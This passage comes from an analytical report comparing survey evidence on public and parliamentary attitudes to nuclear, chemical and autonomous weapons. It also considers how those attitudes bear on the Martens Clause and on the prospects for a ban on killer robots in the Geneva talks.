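In Allison and colleagues' estimates, changing a conventional strike into a nuclear one reduced approval by more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". For an attack on Russia with a 65% chance of success, the estimates imply a rating of about 2.3 for a conventional strike with massive deaths and 1.9 for a nuclear strike with only some. This suggests that using a nuclear weapon affected support more than casualties did, although Allison and colleagues call casualties the main influence, and more respondents rated casualties as very important to them than rated the type of weapon that way.

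Most respondents would also give up effectiveness to avoid nuclear use. When a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than a non-nuclear one, 76% still chose the non-nuclear strike. This contradicts *Atomic Aversion*, although the alternatives here were more varied and the enemy was a nuclear power rather than a terrorist group.

### Why the two results might differ

The disagreement over chemical and nuclear weapons is smaller than the opposite rankings suggest. *Too brutal for war* found a gap of only 0.18 points between the two, about a seventh of a standard deviation, while both scored far below conventional weapons. A fairly small change in the design could reverse a gap of that size.

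Allison and colleagues suggest that respondents in *The lesser evil?* disliked chemical weapons because of their link with rogue states, a link that Allison and colleagues' own survey did not mention. That may be part of the reason. But Smetana and colleagues report this link from a follow-up study, so people probably already had it in mind, and Americans in January 2023 should have had it in mind too.

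Controlling for casualties does not obviously explain the difference either. Respondents in *The lesser evil?* thought nuclear weapons were more destructive and still preferred them to chemical weapons. Holding deaths equal should therefore have removed the main argument against nuclear weapons and made chemical weapons look even worse.

That assumes respondents accepted the death tolls. "Some" is vague, and a person who reads it next to "nuclear" may imagine far more deaths than one who reads it next to "chemical". The detailed estimates fit this possibility. Respondents rated nuclear strikes about 0.28 points below chemical ones when both would kill "some" people, but only about 0.11 points below when both would kill "a massive amount". The gap may also have narrowed because approval of nuclear strikes was already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

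The choice of enemy is a more likely explanation. China and Russia can answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and earlier American experiments found less support for nuclear strikes on nuclear-armed opponents than on others. Allison and colleagues discount retaliation as an explanation because respondents expected a significant counterattack about as often after conventional strikes (87.1%) as after chemical ones (87.6%), and less often after nuclear strikes than after biological ones. But they did not ask how severe the counterattack would be. A respondent who expected missiles after a conventional strike and the destruction of American cities after a nuclear one would answer "yes" both times.

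Timing may have mattered too. Smetana and Vranka published their first comparison before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while Allison and colleagues asked their questions eleven months into the war, a few weeks after a poll in which 69% of Americans said they were anxious about nuclear war. The Prague researchers have newer data that could help test this. They included an experiment on nuclear and chemical weapons in a survey of 5,002 people in the United States and Europe in September and October 2023, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024).

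Allison and colleagues' format also drew more attention to the weapons. They gave every respondent a short summary of each type of weapon and then showed them twenty strikes, many of which differed in little but the weapon used. Respondents who see six weapons side by side may rank them by general reputation. In Smetana and Vranka's study, each type of strike was a separate treatment, so respondents had to judge it on its own.

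These differences could well explain the conflicting results, but nobody has varied them one at a time, so it is too early to say which weapon Americans find worse. The two groups of researchers have ties to each other. Lauren Sukin and Stephen Herzog have written with Smetana and Vranka, and Sukin, who works at Oxford, is also affiliated with the Peace Research Center Prague. Charles University helped to fund *Too brutal for war*.

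The experiments on nuclear and autonomous weapons both suggest that people care about the consequences of a strike and, separately, about the kind of weapon used. Most respondents in the 2022 drone survey wanted a human pilot even when both drones posed the same risk to civilians, and Allison and colleagues found an aversion to nuclear weapons even when deaths and effectiveness were held constant. The aversion to autonomous weapons looks much easier to overcome. Most respondents preferred the autonomous drone when it had a modest safety advantage, whereas Americans rated a nuclear strike with few deaths below a conventional strike with many more. The comparison is rough because one group chose between two drones and the other rated attacks on a factory. *Atomic Aversion* also found nuclear attitudes quite flexible. People have had eighty years of pictures from Hiroshima and campaigns against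 the bomb to form a view of nuclear weapons. Few have seen an autonomous weapon at work, and their opinions may harden once they do.

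## Whether public attitudes influence governments and the case for a ban

Public opinion about a weapon affects policy only if politicians share it or respond to it. Smetana and his colleagues have studied both possibilities by questioning members of parliament and government officials. These studies covered nuclear or chemical weapons, not autonomous ones, so any conclusions about killer robots are inferences from a different case.

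### What German politicians and citizens think

In 2020 the United States kept about twenty nuclear bombs at Büchel Air Base in Germany under a NATO arrangement called nuclear sharing, in which German pilots would drop the bombs in a war. For *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (Onderco and Smetana, 2021), the polling firm YouGov put the same questions to 101 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and to a representative sample of 2,020 citizens. Respondents rated statements on a six-point scale or answered that they didn't know. The researchers then grouped the ratings into "agree" and "disagree".

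| Statement about the US weapons in Germany | Members of parliament: agree / disagree | Citizens: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| They deter nuclear attacks on NATO countries | 57% / 40% | 34% / 42% |
| They deter non-nuclear attacks on NATO countries | 40% / 39% | 38% / 36% |
| They give Germany political weight within NATO | 53% / 46% | 37% / 40% |
| They should not be withdrawn under any circumstances | 42% / 55% | 25% / 49% |
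| They can go if the US and Russia agree on further arms control | 55% / 40% | 49% / 24% |
| They should go without any preconditions | 32% / 60% | 41% / 31% |
| Using them in a war over the Baltics could be legitimate (average of four scenarios) | 7% / 77% | 14% / 58% |

The four scenarios in the last row ranged from a demonstrative explosion over an unpopulated area to a strike on the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad after Russia had used a nuclear weapon against NATO troops. Only 13% of the politicians and 18% of the citizens supported the most acceptable option, which was to answer a Russian demonstration with a similar one.

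Several rows show an elite–public gap, a difference between the attitudes of politicians and ordinary citizens. Some of it comes from the many citizens who had no opinion, about a quarter on the two deterrence questions. But the gap remains among people who took a side. In that group, 59% of the politicians and 45% of the citizens thought that the weapons deter nuclear attacks, while 35% of the politicians and 57% of the citizens wanted them removed unconditionally. With only 101 politicians, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points, so small differences mean little. The members who agreed to take part may also differ from those who declined, although the sample resembled the whole Bundestag in party, gender and region.

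The politicians had more faith in the weapons as a deterrent and were also more opposed to using them. Onderco and Smetana find this paradoxical, because a threat deters only if the enemy thinks somebody might carry it out. They suggest that politicians hear more diplomatic talk about how unacceptable nuclear use is and know more about its consequences. This would fit Tannenwald's view that the nuclear taboo is "increasingly an elite phenomenon". Another possible explanation is that politicians are careful with pollsters, because they have more to lose than ordinary citizens if an endorsement of even an imaginary nuclear strike leaks. Some may also hope that a bluff would be enough to deter an enemy.

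Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, also compared German citizens with parliamentarians. They reported gaps on nuclear use, deterrence, withdrawal and the feasibility of global nuclear disarmament. The samples seem to be the ones from 2020; if so, the two articles are a single piece of evidence about Germany. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) surveyed British parliamentarians and citizens for *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, and Peace Research Center Prague's *Research Article* describes the gaps they found as "substantial".

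In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, an independent study of why such gaps exist, Logan (2025) argues that most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. The same is probably true of autonomous weapons, so a gap would be unsurprising there too, but we can't infer from the nuclear results whether elites or the public would be more opposed. *Algorithmic Aversion?* itself warns that political elites and the military may see these weapons quite differently from the public.

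### Whether politicians respond to the public

Politicians can give way to voters even when they disagree with them. Before the 2021 German elections, several party manifestos called for the withdrawal of American nuclear bombs, and *Permissive dissensus*, an article on German nuclear policy, treats this as a reflection of public scepticism. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, predicts that Germans will return to the pro-disarmament views they held before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that this will limit how far the government can expand its role in nuclear deterrence. Both claims are plausible, but manifestos would also match opinion polls if the parties had persuaded their voters, or if parties and voters had reacted to the same events.

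An experiment can separate these possibilities because researchers control what each participant is told about public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports one with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees in policy roles. Each participant read three scenarios, in which the researchers varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike. In one, Iran had carried out a chemical attack and the participant's own country was considering a nuclear response. In another, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. The third was a conflict between India and Pakistan, which participants judged as outsiders.

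The effect was clearest for Iran. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), participants who read that the public favoured a strike were significantly more likely to endorse one, and also more likely to believe that their country would carry it out. In the North Korean scenario, public opinion influenced the British officials but had no statistically significant effect on the American officials or the parliamentarians. All groups found Indian nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them.

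The team suggests that other considerations matter more once somebody else has broken the nuclear taboo. That may be right, but the mixed result is hard to interpret because surveys of politicians are usually small, and a modest effect can easily be significant in one group but not in another. The shift among British officials is still interesting because they don't face elections, so fear of losing votes cannot be the only reason people in government pay attention to the public. They might take public support as a sign that a strike would be legitimate, or they might think their job is to carry out what the public wants.

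*Atomic Responsiveness* shows that information about public opinion can change what politicians and officials say they would prefer. It is less certain that this information would change an actual decision. Participants in the experiment read about the public's view in a short text, but in a real crisis there may be no poll, or several with conflicting results. Most of the participants would also have no direct say over a nuclear launch.

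Drawing on the results, co-author Lauren Sukin says in an interview for Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making* that public education and messages that reinforce the norm against nuclear use may help to restrain leaders. But public support for a strike also makes politicians more willing to endorse one.

The study also drew a response from a campaigner, Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, who criticised it on social media. The Prague centre published the exchange in its *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"*. Stephen Herzog replied for the team in *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading* (2026), which argues for keeping analysis and advocacy apart. At least one campaigner has therefore taken the team's nuclear work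 seriously enough to argue with it, but this is not evidence that the work has changed a campaign or a policy.

### Whether the public responds to politicians

Politicians also influence public opinion, as Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue in an article on support for nuclear arms control. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, arms control has become so complex that people know little about it and rely on simple rules of thumb. Their opinions are therefore easily swayed by "elite cues", signals from experts and politicians about what to think.

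Herzog, Baron and Gibbons tested how cues about other people's opinions affect Americans' views of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. Most Americans supported eliminating nuclear weapons, but support for the treaty fell significantly when respondents read that elites or social groups opposed it, as the researchers recall in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

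This result suggests that polls about killer robots may overstate the support a ban would keep during a real campaign. The polls usually do not mention who is for or against a treaty, but in a campaign, citizens of a country that wants to keep the weapons would hear their defence minister argue that a ban was naive or dangerous. If opinion on autonomous weapons responds as opinion on the nuclear treaty did, the majority for a ban would shrink. It might not, because Herzog and colleagues' respondents already lived under a nuclear deterrent that their government had defended for decades, and few governments have yet made a comparable case for autonomous weapons to their own public.

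Because governments and the public influence each other, it is also hard to tell which is leading. When both oppose a ban, either may have taken that position first. The poll results that campaigners use to put pressure on politicians may partly reflect what politicians said the year before.

### The Martens Clause and the "public conscience"

Campaigners have a legal as well as a political reason to care about polls. The Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no specific treaty covers. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at The Hague in 1899, and it is now in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions.

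No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners appeal to the Martens Clause. As *Algorithmic Aversion?* explains, they argue that polls show most people oppose these weapons, so using them would go against the public conscience and violate the clause. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note that interpretations of the clause differ, although concerns about public conscience have driven negotiations on other weapons.

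The clause could be read cautiously, as only reminding states that something is not automatically allowed just because no treaty forbids it. The campaigners need a bolder reading, in which public condemnation alone can make a weapon unlawful. They also need a way to determine what the public conscience is. Carpenter and Horowitz had already disagreed about whether a survey experiment could measure it, and the 2022 drone experiment makes the question harder. The word "conscience" suggests fairly settled views, but most respondents in that experiment preferred the human pilot until they read that the machine was modestly less likely to hit civilians.

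Respondents who pick the drone that kills fewer civilians may be following their conscience, so their aversion to autonomous weapons may still have been a matter of conscience. On that view, the public conscience would condemn inaccurate autonomous weapons and favour accurate ones, and a government that wanted to deploy accurate ones could cite the Martens Clause in its defence.

### Would support for a ban last?

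Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude from the elasticity they found that, if autonomous weapons become better than human-operated ones at telling civilians from fighters, public support for restrictions may not last and people may even start to demand the weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* makes this claim tentatively in its introduction ("we could potentially observe" growing demand) and more firmly in its conclusion ("the public will support them").

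The cautious version is better supported. Respondents chose between two drones for a single strike, and nobody asked them about a treaty. Someone could prefer the more accurate drone in that village and still want every country to give up such weapons, for instance because their own soldiers and cities might one day be targets. Only one side had drones in the vignette, but a treaty would bind both. Still, preferring the more accurate drone probably makes a ban seem less urgent.

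The team doesn't think its findings make regulation pointless, because the technology may never outperform human decision-makers. Part of the aversion also seems to be non-contingent, so better technology would not remove it. The best evidence for such aversion is the sizeable minority who thought killing by computer less ethical.

The team recommends that campaigners combine arguments about accidents with arguments that killing by machine is inherently wrong. Warnings that killer robots are unpredictable and indiscriminate may mobilise people in the short run, but they lose force if the weapons improve. Moral arguments don't have this weakness, though they persuade fewer people.

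This seems sensible, but the team inferred it from what people said about two drones. It did not test which campaign message raised support for a treaty. The two arguments may also undermine each other. A campaigner who spends years warning about errors teaches people that errors are the problem, and a manufacturer can then offer to fix them. Since most respondents saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity, a plain statement that humans should make the decision to kill might work better than an appeal to dignity.

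Timing could help the campaigners, because public support only has to last until governments conclude a treaty. The treaty wouldn't lapse if public opinion later changed. States can withdraw from treaties, but doing so is usually harder than never joining.

News from real wars may also push opinion the other way. Jungherr and colleagues mention reports that AI helped select targets for the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, and they say that reports of civilian casualties strengthened concerns about such systems.

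A more basic reply to the team is that a ban need not rest on majority opinion. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill somebody, it remains wrong even when most respondents prefer the machine. A legal argument can likewise start from existing rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. This reply is sound, but campaigners who rely on it cannot also use the majority opposed to the weapons in the Ipsos polls as a moral argument for a ban, because the reply makes majority opinion irrelevant to the moral case. The polls would still matter politically, because governments have to agree to a treaty and some of them listen to voters.

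### Where principled opposition matters

The nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots* helps to show how far the moral objection extends. Jungherr and colleagues asked about six military uses of AI and also measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy. Respondents rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable.

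Principled opposition to killing by machine made almost no difference to support across the six uses taken together. Its standardised coefficient was −0.02, with a 95% interval that included zero, compared with −0.17 for the fully autonomous killing of enemy units. People who hold this objection thus don't extend it to satellite images, evacuation routes or the jamming of enemy communications.

That favours a narrow ban over a broad campaign against military AI, which would have little principled opposition to build on. Even for autonomous killing, a general belief that AI benefits society (0.74) was a much stronger predictor than the moral objection. The survey cannot show that one attitude causes the other. But if people come to think better of AI because it helps them at work or at home, they may also mind autonomous weapons less, even if the weapons have not become more accurate.

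People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues expected. One of their explanations is that these respondents think their country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. If so, general warnings about AI might do little to build support for a ban, whereas a treaty that also bound those rivals would address the worry directly.

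The −0.17 figure comes from a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. The question described a defensive system, and they expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon. They also left out objections based on consequences, such as fear of civilian deaths, so the survey does not test Rosendorf and colleagues' finding about accuracy.

### The talks in Geneva

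Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts to recommend what to do. By the time of *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a growing divide between states interested in the technology and states worried about its humanitarian effects had prevented any substantive progress. Campaigners were considering a different forum, where willing states could agree on a ban among themselves.

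The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 but did not give anyone a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty. Work will continue until 2028 on an instrument whose legal force the states have yet to decide. If the team is right that public opposition is elastic, the delay is a risk for supporters of a ban, because the weapons may become more accurate in the meantime. But accidents during that time could turn the public further against the weapons.
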